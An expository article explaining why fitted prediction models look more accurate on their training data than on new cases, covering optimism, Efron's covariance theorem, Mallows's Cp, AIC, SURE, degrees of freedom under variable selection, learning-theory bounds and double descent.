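# Why fitted models look more accurate than they are, and how validation measures their true accuracy

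## What are apparent and out-of-sample performance?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to guess something unknown, such as whether a patient will survive an operation. Statisticians and engineers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, and it is usually more accurate on those cases than on new ones. Apparent performance is the model's score on the cases used to fit it. Out-of-sample performance is its expected score on new cases from the same population. Optimism is the amount by which apparent performance is better than out-of-sample performance.

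Measuring how well a model predicts is usually called validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, are wary of the word because "validated" sounds like an endorsement. Many models that have had some validation still perform poorly, and nobody can prove a model permanently valid, because performance varies between places and periods.

### Population, sample, rule and loss

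The population is the full range of cases the model might be applied to. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x holds the inputs and y is the outcome. In the medical example from *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983), x might hold a patient's age, weight, sex and disease history, and y might record whether the patient survived a certain operation. The sample is a set of n pairs drawn independently from the population.

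A fitting procedure is a recipe that takes any sample and returns a prediction rule f̂, which gives a prediction f̂(x) for any x. The recipe includes everything the analyst does with the data on the way to the rule, so choosing variables and tuning settings count as part of it. A loss ℓ(y, f̂(x)) is a number for how bad one prediction was. Squared error, (y − f̂(x))², is the common choice when the outcome is a quantity. With these pieces the two kinds of error are:

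- apparent error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)), the average loss over the n cases of the sample;
- out-of-sample error = E[ℓ(y₀, f̂(x₀))], the expected loss on a new pair (x₀, y₀) from the population, with the rule f̂ held fixed.

For an error, where lower is better, optimism is the out-of-sample error minus the apparent error. For a score where higher is better, such as the share of correct predictions, the subtraction is reversed. Positive optimism therefore means that the model did better on the sample used to fit it.

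Fitting means choosing a rule that lies near the observed points, as Efron (1986) put it in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, so those points make the rule look more accurate than it is. Fresh cases avoid this problem because they had no part in the choice. The textbook chapter *Generalization* notes that the rule is already fixed when it is tested on separate data, so estimating its error just means estimating a mean.

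Efron's example used a professional football player's 100 field-goal attempts. A logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) predicted success or failure from the distance of the kick, and it got 31 of the 100 wrong. Efron estimated the optimism at 0.012, which would put the true error rate near 0.32. When Efron refitted the same two-coefficient model to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066.

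### Predicting with an average

The simplest example is a model with no inputs. It predicts every case to be ȳ, the average of n outcomes drawn from a population with mean μ and variance σ².

The error on a new case, y₀ − ȳ, has two independent sources. The new outcome deviates from μ with variance σ², and the average deviates from μ with variance σ²/n, so the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n).

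On the sample, the algebra starts from an identity:

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = Σ(yᵢ − μ)² − n(ȳ − μ)².

The expected value of the right-hand side is nσ² − σ². Dividing by n gives an expected apparent error of σ²(1 − 1/n).

At n = 10 the apparent error is 0.9σ² and the error on new cases is 1.1σ², so the optimism is 0.2σ². Someone who knew μ exactly and predicted it every time would have an error of σ², the lowest possible on new cases. The apparent error is σ²/n lower than that because ȳ is the constant with the smallest squared error on this particular sample, smaller even than the error of μ. On new cases, the error of ȳ is higher than that of μ by the same σ²/n. Statisticians have long divided by n − 1 when estimating a variance for this reason. With 100 observations the figures are 0.99σ² and 1.01σ², a gap few people would care about. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*,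 give the corresponding optimism for least squares with p coefficients as 2σ²p/n, and the average is the case p = 1.

These are expected values, and single samples vary widely around them. In a simulation in Efron's 1983 paper, each sample had 14 cases with two inputs per case. Over 1,000 samples, the rule misclassified about 26% of the cases it was fitted to and 36% of new ones. In a batch of 100 of these samples, optimism averaged 0.096 with a standard deviation of 0.113, so in some samples the apparent error was very probably higher than the error on new cases.

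### One model or the procedure behind it

"Out-of-sample performance" can refer to two different quantities. Fitted-model performance is the expected error of one fitted model on new cases, and procedure performance is the average of that error over all possible samples of the same size. Suppose σ = 1 and n = 10 in the example above. Once the sample is drawn, ȳ is fixed, and its expected squared error on new cases is 1 + (ȳ − μ)². This fitted-model performance is 1.00 if ȳ equals μ and 1.25 if ȳ is half a unit away. The procedure performance is the 1.1 from the last section.

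Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, use the name EvaluateModel for the question of how well one fitted model performs, and EvaluateAlg for the question of how well the procedure that produced it performs. They complain that people treat the two as interchangeable. For example, a paper might claim that logistic regression, a procedure, performs well on a problem, but support the claim by testing one fitted model on one set of held-out data. A hospital about to install a model wants to know how well that model performs, while a researcher proposing a new method needs to know how well the procedure performs, because the proposal implies that it will work on other people's data.

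According to Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, the difference between the fitted model's error and the procedure's error is often negligible in practice, though it can be substantial for very flexible methods, such as random forests (averages of many decision trees), when there are many inputs. The distinction still matters for reading the literature, because terms are used inconsistently. The course notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* warn that "test error" can mean the fitted model's error, the procedure's error, or the score on one specific test set. The distinction also matters for estimation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that in linear regression the usual estimates track the procedure's error better than the fitted model's, even though the fitted model's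 error might seem easier to estimate.

### Old inputs or new cases

The word "new" is also ambiguous. It can mean fresh outcomes for the same inputs as in the sample, as when an agronomist repeats a trial with the same doses of fertiliser. Or it can mean a wholly new case with its own inputs, such as the next patient. Rosset and Tibshirani call the second setting Random-X. They call the first Fixed-X if the inputs were never random and Same-X if they were. Efron's football estimates are about fresh outcomes at the same distances, while the 1983 simulation is about wholly new cases. The distinction doesn't apply to the plain average, which has no inputs.

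Prediction is usually easier at the old inputs than at new ones, because the model has data exactly there. The difference depends on how many coefficients the model has for the amount of data. For least squares with normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, Bates and colleagues give the extra error on wholly new cases as (pσ²/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). For n = 100, the extra error in units of σ² is as follows:

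| Coefficients | Apparent error | Fresh outcomes, same inputs | Wholly new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 |

With five coefficients, the error on new outcomes at the old inputs is practically the same as the error on wholly new cases. With 90, using the first to estimate the error for the next patient would be wrong by a factor of almost six. Most applications involve new patients, customers or documents, so "out-of-sample performance" without further qualification refers to wholly new cases. Many authors use "in-sample error" for the middle column, the error on new outcomes at the same inputs, but others use it for the apparent error. These two errors differ by a factor of three in the 50-coefficient row.

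The ranking of the errors in the last two columns can also reverse. An interpolating model reproduces every training outcome exactly, including its noise. At the same inputs, its predictions therefore differ from fresh outcomes by two independent noise terms, which gives an expected squared error of 2σ². Yet Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that some interpolating models predict wholly new cases well, with an error that approaches σ² as the sample grows.

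### Optimism is not overfitting

That last model has an apparent error of zero and an out-of-sample error close to σ², so its optimism is about σ². Its predictions are still close to the best possible, so a large gap between the two errors doesn't prove overfitting, although people often assume it does. Overfitting means following the noise in the sample so closely that predictions for new cases get worse, which can only be judged by comparison with some other rule.

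Suppose that none of the inputs in the 50-coefficient regression is related to the outcome. Least squares will still estimate 50 coefficients, and the model's error on new cases will be 2.02σ². Ignoring the inputs and predicting the population mean would give an error of σ². The fit has therefore made predictions worse, which we learn by comparing these two errors on new cases, not from the apparent error of 0.50σ².

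A small gap between apparent and out-of-sample performance, or low optimism, does not mean that a model predicts well. A rule that predicts zero for every case, whatever the data, has no optimism on average because it involves no fitting, but it may be useless.

### The usual measures

For quantities, the standard measure is mean squared error. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest measure is the error rate, the share of cases that the model puts in the wrong class, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Both can mislead badly when one class is rare. *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* notes that if one person in 100,000 has a certain cancer, a "test" that always answers no is 99.999% accurate.

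When a model gives probabilities, the error rate also discards information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both count as a yes at a cutoff of 0.5. The Brier score and log loss keep that information. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* as an extension of mean squared error. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the event happens, the squared difference is 0.01 and the log loss is 0.11; if it doesn't happen, they are 0.81 and 2.30. Log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate the average. Lower is better on both measures, and in expectation no predictions score better on either than the true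 probabilities.

The AUC, or c-statistic, measures only how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it compares pairs of cases, it isn't an average of single losses, but its apparent and out-of-sample values are still the values on the sample and on new cases. Collins and colleagues resampled data from CRASH-2, a trial with 20,207 patients, and fitted models for death within 28 days with 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. In small samples the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. The small-sample models presumably did worse than 0.815 on new patients, so their optimism was on average larger than a comparison with 0.815 suggests.

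Dividing every predicted probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the probabilities are right. The calibration slope comes from regressing the outcomes on the model's predictions, which for probabilities means a logistic regression on their log-odds. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones), which is typical of an overfitted model. The slope measures only the spread of the predictions, so they can still be too high or too low overall. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate an ovarian cancer model on 894 new patients. Its AUC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were both good, but there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted.

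An ordinary logistic regression without a penalty always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on the sample used to fit it. Its apparent slope is therefore uninformative, and checking whether its predictions are too extreme requires other cases.

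## Why does a model do too well on the data it was fitted to, and by how much?

Fitting usually means searching a set of candidate rules for the one with the lowest loss on the sample. This search alone makes the apparent error too low on average, for any loss and any kind of model. The size of this bias depends on the details, but there is an exact formula for squared error.

### The minimisation argument

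Let F be the set of candidate rules, such as all straight lines. Write L_S(f) for the average loss of a rule f on the sample and L(f) for its expected loss on a new case. The fitted rule f̂ has the lowest L_S in F. Some other rule, f°, has the lowest L in F. Nobody knows which rule that is, but it doesn't depend on the sample. Then:

- L_S(f̂) ≤ L_S(f°), because f̂ has the lowest loss on the sample;
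- E[L_S(f°)] = L(f°), because the sample played no part in picking f°, so its average loss there is an unbiased estimate of its true loss;
- L(f°) ≤ L(f̂), because no rule in F has a lower true loss than f°.

Combining these gives E[L_S(f̂)] ≤ L(f°) ≤ E[L(f̂)]. The lowest loss any rule in F can achieve lies between the expected apparent error and the expected error on new cases. For the plain average in the last section, the three quantities were σ²(1 − 1/n), σ² and σ²(1 + 1/n).

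This reasoning also applies to rules that don't make predictions. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, apply it to business decisions, where the effect is called the Optimizer's Curse. In one of their examples, an investor uses 100 past observations to choose a portfolio with 40 weights, and the average cost over those observations understates the portfolio's true expected cost.

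The argument depends on four conditions: the fit reaches the minimum, the analyst scores the model with the loss that the fit minimised, the analyst chose F before looking at the data, and new cases come from the same population as the sample. These conditions often fail. A neural network whose training stops early doesn't reach the minimum. Logistic regression minimises log loss, so the argument covers its log loss but not its error rate or AUC.

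*Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) gives a version of the proof that does not use f°. It introduces a second, imaginary sample S′ from the same population, with its own fitted rule f̂′. On the first sample, the loss of f̂ is no higher than that of f̂′. The first sample is new data for f̂′, so the expected loss of f̂′ there is its expected out-of-sample error, which is the same as that of f̂. This version also works for a fit that minimises the loss plus a fixed penalty, because the expected penalty is the same for both rules and cancels.

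### Efron's optimism theorem

The inequality gives only the direction of the bias. For squared error, Efron's theorem gives its exact size when the new data are fresh outcomes at the same inputs.

Suppose yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the true mean at the i-th input and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². Let μ̂ᵢ be the fitted value, and let yᵢ* be a fresh outcome at the same input, independent of the sample. Its prediction error has two parts:

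yᵢ* − μ̂ᵢ = (yᵢ* − μᵢ) − (μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ).

Squaring and taking expectations gives

E(yᵢ* − μ̂ᵢ)² = σ² + E(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)².

The cross term is zero because the fresh noise is independent of the fit. The same steps for the outcome in the sample give

E(yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² = σ² + E(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2E[(yᵢ − μᵢ)(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)].

This time the cross term stays, because yᵢ helped to determine μ̂ᵢ. Since yᵢ − μᵢ has mean zero, the last expectation is just Cov(yᵢ, μ̂ᵢ). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2Cov(yᵢ, μ̂ᵢ), and averaging over the sample gives the theorem:

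expected optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, μ̂ᵢ) = (2σ²/n) × df, where df = Σ Cov(yᵢ, μ̂ᵢ)/σ².

The quantity df is the effective degrees of freedom, which measures how strongly the fitted values follow the observed outcomes. As Patil and colleagues point out, the theorem places no conditions on the fitting procedure. It holds even if the procedure doesn't minimise anything and the model is wrong.

A wrong model doesn't add to this kind of optimism either. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, split E(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)² into squared bias and variance, and the squared bias is the same in the apparent error and the error on fresh outcomes. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the misfit raises both errors equally, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other.

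For many procedures the fitted values are a linear function of the outcomes, μ̂ = Hy, where the matrix H depends only on the inputs. Raising yᵢ by one unit raises its fitted value by hᵢᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of H. The sum of these entries, the trace of H, is df. For the plain average each hᵢᵢ is 1/n, so df = 1 and the optimism is 2σ²/n, as before. For an interpolating model each fitted value equals its outcome, so df = n however well or badly the model predicts elsewhere.

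### Least squares with p coefficients

In least squares, H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is the n × p table of inputs. The trace doesn't change when the factors rotate, so tr(H) = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = p. The effective degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients. If the linear model is also correct and the noise terms are uncorrelated, all three errors follow:

- On the sample, the residuals are (I − H)ε. Because H is a projection, their expected sum of squares is σ²(n − p), and the apparent error is σ²(1 − p/n).
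- For fresh outcomes at the same inputs, the theorem adds 2σ²p/n, which gives σ²(1 + p/n).
- For a new case with inputs x₀, the prediction has variance σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the expected value of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). The prediction variance then averages σ²p/(n − p − 1), and the error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

These formulas give the figures in the last section's table. With 100 cases and 50 coefficients, the error on new cases is 1.52σ² higher than the apparent error. Efron's theorem accounts for σ² of that gap, and the other 0.52σ² comes from predicting at new inputs.

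The covariance Σ cancels, so correlation among Gaussian inputs makes no difference, but the shape of the input distribution matters. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with n = 100 and p = 50, the Gaussian formula was also very accurate for uniformly distributed inputs, but it underestimated the error for heavy-tailed inputs, where a new case can lie far from anything in the sample. If the true relationship isn't linear, the error on new cases rises further. In their nonlinear simulations, the misfit was larger at new inputs than at the old ones, and the apparent error doesn't include the difference.

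The factor 1 − p/n is an average, and individual samples vary around it. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) derives the same factor as an approximation for maximum likelihood fits, using an entropy-based measure of residual variance. It also shows that the ratio of the variance at the fitted parameters to the variance at the true ones, both computed on the sample, approximately follows a Beta distribution with parameters (n − p)/2 and p/2. For n = 100 and p = 50, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.07. In nearly every such sample, the residual variance would be at least a third lower with the fitted coefficients than with the true ones.

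### Adding the missing amount back

If we know how large the optimism is on average, we can add it to the apparent error. Mallows's Cp does this for least squares:

Cp = apparent error + 2σ²p/n.

With 50 coefficients and 100 cases, Cp adds σ² to an apparent error that averages 0.5σ², which gives the correct 1.5σ². Because bias cancels in Efron's theorem, Cp is right on average even when the linear model is wrong. It assumes that the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance, and that the analyst chose the inputs without looking at the outcomes. It also requires a value for σ², which analysts usually estimate as the residual sum of squares divided by n − p, often from a larger model than the one under study. If that larger model misses part of the signal, the missing part inflates the estimate of σ² and makes the penalty too big.

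A correction that is right on average can still make the estimate worse for a particular sample. In a small example, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), an overview article, fits a fourth-degree polynomial, with five coefficients, to 20 simulated points with noise variance 2. The apparent error was 1.99, and the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs was 2.40. Adding the Cp penalty of 2 × 2 × 5/20 = 1 gives an estimate of 2.99, which is further from 2.40 than the uncorrected figure. The apparent error happened to be high in this sample, since a correct model with five coefficients would have an average apparent error of 1.5.

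Cp also leaves out the extra error that comes from predicting at new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani add the missing term for Gaussian inputs and a correct linear model. When σ² is estimated from the same fit, their formula becomes the residual sum of squares times (n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)), a criterion that Tukey had proposed in 1967. In the 50-coefficient example, the expected residual sum of squares is 50σ², so the formula gives 2.02σ². In their simulations, this version did well even when the true relationship was nonlinear, while the version that used the true σ² did very poorly. The estimated σ² did better because it includes some of the misfit, which raises the penalty, though this is a lucky side effect rather than a principled correction.

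Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, also corrects for optimism in models fitted by maximum likelihood. Its usual form is −2 × log-likelihood + 2p. Dividing by 2n gives the apparent log loss plus p/n, so the implied optimism of the log loss is p/n. This result relies on a large-sample approximation and assumes that the data come from a model of the kind the analyst fitted.

The approximation can be fairly inaccurate in data sets of ordinary size. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* reports a simulation based on 200 transplant patients and a logistic regression that used 17 coefficients to predict anaemia. The simulation repeatedly generated new outcomes from the fitted probabilities, refitted the model each time, and measured how closely the fitted log-odds followed the outcomes. The effective degrees of freedom averaged about 23 instead of 17, so AIC would have added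 only about three quarters of the required correction, even though there were nearly 12 patients per coefficient and the model had the correct form.

Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, covers fits that aren't linear in the outcomes. It rests on a fact about the normal distribution. If Z is standard normal with density φ, then zφ(z) = −φ′(z), and integration by parts gives E[Z g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)] for any sufficiently smooth function g. Applied to the noise in yᵢ, this becomes

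Cov(yᵢ, μ̂ᵢ) = σ² E[∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yᵢ].

The covariance depends on the unknown population, but the derivative can come from the data at hand, so

SURE = apparent error + (2σ²/n) Σ ∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yᵢ.

For a linear fit the derivative is hᵢᵢ, and for least squares SURE is the same as Cp. SURE covers more kinds of fit, but it needs normal noise, a known σ² and a fit that changes continuously as the outcomes change. Choosing a tuning setting by its SURE value brings some optimism back. Tibshirani and Rosset study this problem in *Excess Optimism*, and *A comment and erratum on “Excess Optimism”* (Cauchois, Ali and Duchi, 2021) corrects an error in their paper.

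Some procedures are too complicated for any of these formulas. For squared error at fixed inputs, *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) bounds the optimism by refitting the procedure instead of working out its degrees of freedom. *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025) extends this method to other convex losses.

### Error rates and logistic regression

Efron's 1986 paper extended the theorem to yes-or-no outcomes, including the case where the score is the error rate, the share of cases classified wrongly. If the outcome yᵢ and the predicted class ŷᵢ are both coded as 0 or 1, then (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the error rate is a mean squared error. The derivation above still applies, and the expected optimism of the error rate is (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ). Yes-or-no outcomes don't all have the same variance, but that matters only when we divide by a common σ².

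If πᵢ is the true probability of a yes, the covariance is

πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) × [P(ŷᵢ = 1 | yᵢ = 1) − P(ŷᵢ = 1 | yᵢ = 0)].

A case therefore adds to the optimism only if its own outcome could change its own predicted class. For logistic regression, Efron approximates the total as

(2/n) Σ π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ) √dᵢ φ(cᵢ/√dᵢ),

where cᵢ is the distance from the fitted log-odds to the cutoff and dᵢ is the estimated variance of those log-odds. Most of the sum comes from cases near the cutoff. The variance dᵢ grows as the data shrink, which is why the estimated optimism for the field-goal model was so much larger with 20 kicks than with 100.

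The same paper covers a family of losses, replacing ŷᵢ in the covariance with a transformed prediction that depends on the loss. For log loss, the transformed prediction is the fitted log-odds. In large samples, its covariances with the outcomes sum to about p, which gives AIC again.

Efron tested the error-rate formula on 100 simulated samples of 20 cases each, using a model with three coefficients. The apparent error rate averaged 0.254 and the true rate 0.342. The true rate was higher than the apparent rate in 80% of samples. After adding the estimated optimism to the apparent rate, the true rate was higher than the corrected rate in 54% of samples, close to an even split.

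The formula was nearly unbiased for the average optimism, but it did not identify which samples were more optimistic. The correlation between estimated and actual optimism was −0.84, probably because when the two classes happen to overlap a lot in a sample, many cases lie near the cutoff and the formula gives a large correction, even though the apparent error is already high by chance and needs little correction.

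### The cost of searching among variables

So far p has been the number of coefficients in a model that the analyst fixed in advance. In practice, people often start with many candidate variables and keep the ones that seem to help. Best-subset selection does this systematically by looking for the set of variables with the best least-squares fit, usually with a penalty for each variable. If it selects three variables, p = 3 is too low to use in Cp or AIC, because the outcomes determined which variables to keep as well as their coefficients.

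Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, measured degrees of freedom in a simulation with 20 outcomes and 10 correlated candidate variables. Best-subset selection used about nine degrees of freedom when it kept slightly fewer than three variables on average. The lasso, which selects variables by penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, used only as many degrees of freedom as the average number of variables it kept.

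A case that can be worked out exactly helps to explain this. Take 100 outcomes that are pure noise with variance 1, and 100 candidate variables that are uncorrelated and scaled to unit length. The least-squares coefficient of each variable is then a standard normal number, independent of the others. Best-subset selection keeps the coefficients whose absolute value exceeds some threshold and sets the rest to zero. The lasso makes the same selection but also moves every kept coefficient towards zero by the amount of the threshold. With a threshold of 1, both keep about 32 variables on average:

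| Fit | Effective degrees of freedom | Apparent error | Error on fresh outcomes, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on 32 variables fixed in advance | 32 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Best-subset selection | 80 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Lasso | 32 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

A noise coefficient that the analyst chose in advance has an expected square of 1. One that was kept because it was larger than 1 has an expected square of about 2.5 and uses about 2.5 degrees of freedom instead of one. Tibshirani calls the degrees of freedom beyond the number of variables kept the search degrees of freedom. In this example there are 48, the most at any threshold.

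An analyst who counted only the 32 selected variables would add 0.63 to the apparent error of 0.20 and get 0.83. Since predicting zero every time has an error of 1, the analyst would conclude that these variables improve the predictions, when they actually raise the error to 1.80.

The lasso searches for which variables to keep, but it also shrinks their coefficients, which offsets the effect of the search, so its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of variables kept. When the variables are uncorrelated, a coefficient stays at zero until its least-squares value passes a threshold, then rises one for one with that value. Because the coefficient doesn't jump, Stein's formula applies and gives this result. The result also holds for correlated variables, given normal noise, a penalty fixed in advance and a mild condition that rules out certain exact linear relations among the inputs.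 In best-subset selection, a coefficient jumps from zero to its full value at the threshold, and Stein's formula leaves out the effect of the jump. Tibshirani proved that the jumps raise the degrees of freedom when the variables are uncorrelated, and *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (2016) proves this for best-subset selection without that restriction.

A search adds more degrees of freedom when the best candidate models fit about equally well. Tibshirani also considered 100 variables, of which ten have true coefficients of 8, eight times the standard deviation of the noise. At a threshold that keeps ten variables, selection finds the same ten in practically every sample, so the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. At a threshold that keeps five on average, many sets of five fit about equally well, so the selection depends on the noise, and the search adds more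 than 30 degrees of freedom.

If all 100 coefficients equal 8 and the threshold keeps about half of them, the fit has well over 300 degrees of freedom, more than three times the number of outcomes, because a small change in one outcome can move its own fitted value from 0 to 8. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, show that degrees of freedom have no upper limit for some procedures, and they argue that this makes them a poor measure of model complexity. That is a fair objection to the name, but the theorem still holds, and a fit with 300 degrees of freedom has an expected optimism of 6σ² when n = 100.

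The amount of overfitting that a stepwise or best-subset search adds depends on the unknown true coefficients, so the analyst usually has no simple number to put into Cp or AIC in place of p.

### Can optimism be negative?

In a single sample, a model can by chance have a lower error on new data than on the data it was fitted to. This can't happen on average if the fit minimises the same loss used to score it. For other procedures, Efron's theorem shows that whether it happens on average depends on the sign of a covariance, at least when the new data are fresh outcomes at the same inputs.

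In a *Comment* on a 2004 paper by Efron, Zhang gives conditions that determine the sign of the covariance between an outcome yᵢ and its fitted value. If raising yᵢ while holding the other outcomes fixed never lowers its fitted value, the covariance is zero or positive, and so is the expected optimism. If raising yᵢ never raises its fitted value, both are zero or negative, and the apparent error tends to be too high. The argument covers Efron's whole family of losses.

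This also applies to the error rate of logistic regression, which the minimisation argument doesn't cover because logistic regression doesn't minimise the error rate. Changing a case's outcome from no to yes can only raise its fitted probability, so its predicted class either stays the same or changes to yes. The expected optimism of the error rate at the same inputs is therefore never negative.

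Expected optimism is negative only if the fitting procedure pushes fitted values away from their own outcomes, and it is hard to think of a reason to fit a model that way. If each case's fitted value were the average of the other n − 1 outcomes in the sample, the covariance between fitted value and outcome would be zero, and so would the expected optimism. Subtracting a tenth of the case's own outcome from that average would make the covariance −0.1σ² and the expected optimism −0.2σ².

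## Do more flexible models always overstate their accuracy more?

More flexible models don't always overstate their accuracy more. Adding coefficients to a least-squares fit raises its optimism, the amount by which it overstates its accuracy, as long as there are fewer coefficients than observations. Beyond that point optimism can fall again, so a model with 300 coefficients can overstate its accuracy less than one with 50. A model with more optimism than its rivals can still predict new cases best.

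Suppose an analyst has 100 observations and many independent, normally distributed inputs. Together the inputs explain a variance of 5σ², and the noise adds σ². The analyst adds inputs in a fixed order, and each one explains a fifth of what the earlier ones left unexplained. If we count the unexplained part as extra noise, the formulas from the last section give these errors in units of σ²:

| Coefficients | Apparent error | Error on new cases | Optimism |
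|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.00 | 10.90 |

The model with five coefficients has the least optimism, but the one with 20 predicts best. Anyone choosing by apparent error would pick the model with 90, which predicts worst by far.

Two interpolating models both have zero apparent error, so apparent error can't be used to choose between them. The optimism of each model equals its error on new cases.

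### The U-shaped curve and the bounds behind it

The errors on new cases in the table follow the U-shaped curve shown in statistics textbooks. Adding coefficients lowers a model's bias, because the model misses less of the signal, but raises its variance, because the coefficients vary more from sample to sample. The best model in the table is between the extremes, with 20 coefficients.

Learning theorists arrived at a similar warning by asking how large the gap could be for any rule in the candidate set F. Take a yes-or-no outcome and one rule chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on n cases by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). If F contains M rules, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most M exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every rule in F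 at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

out-of-sample error ≤ apparent error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With a million rules, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.029. The bound covers every rule, so it also covers the one selected by fitting.

Most model families contain infinitely many rules, so we need a substitute for M. One is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in F can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label some sets of three points in all eight ways but can't label any set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

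Another substitute is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in F can match random labels. To compute it, we give each case a random label sᵢ of +1 or −1, find the highest average of sᵢf(xᵢ) that any rule in F achieves, and average that maximum over many sets of labels. The result is 0 for a single fixed rule and 1 for a set that can reproduce any labels. For error rates, the bound adds roughly this number to the apparent error, so it guarantees nothing when the complexity is 1.

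Both quantities describe the set of candidate models, not how the fitting procedure chooses among them. Patil and colleagues give the example of a linear model fitted by plain least squares and by heavily penalised least squares. The Rademacher complexity is the same for both, but the degrees of freedom differ.

### The random-label experiment

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that these bounds could explain little about deep neural networks. They trained networks on real images with random labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recounts, and their accuracy on test images stayed at chance. Yet networks of the same kind predicted well after training on the true labels.

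A family of networks that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even for the network trained on true labels. The experiment showed that a bound based only on what an architecture could fit is usually too loose to be useful. It didn't refute the bounds, which are theorems, or show that deep networks predict badly. It also produced two models with nearly the same apparent accuracy, although one predicted well and the other was worthless.

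In a later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test for proposed measures of generalisation. A measure that comes out the same for true and random labels can't be a good one.

### Why error peaks and then falls

In double descent, the error on new cases falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous in 2019, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to at least 1989. The mechanism is easiest to see in least squares.

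While the number of coefficients, p, is smaller than the number of observations, n, least squares has one solution. As p approaches n, some combinations of coefficients barely affect the fitted values, so fitting a little more of the noise through them requires very large coefficients. The effects of these coefficients mostly cancel at the training inputs but not at new inputs, where the predictions vary widely. This is why the variance of the predictions, σ²p/(n − p − 1), grows rapidly near p = n. At p = n, exactly one set of coefficients reproduces every outcome, so it is the least-squares solution however large the coefficients are.

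Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the outcomes. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Its prediction at x₀ is x₀ᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. For independent inputs with variance 1, the noise in y gives this prediction an average variance of σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] over new cases. The matrix XXᵀ has n rows and is a sum over p columns, so n and p have swapped places compared with the earlier derivation. For Gaussian inputs the expected variance is therefore

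σ²n/(p − n − 1),

which falls as p grows. With more inputs there are more ways to reproduce the same noise, and the smallest coefficients that do it get smaller.

If the inputs are unrelated to the outcome, the error on new cases is σ² plus this variance. For n = 100, that error is 12.1σ² with 110 coefficients, 3.0σ² with 150 and 1.5σ² with 300. The apparent error is zero in each case.

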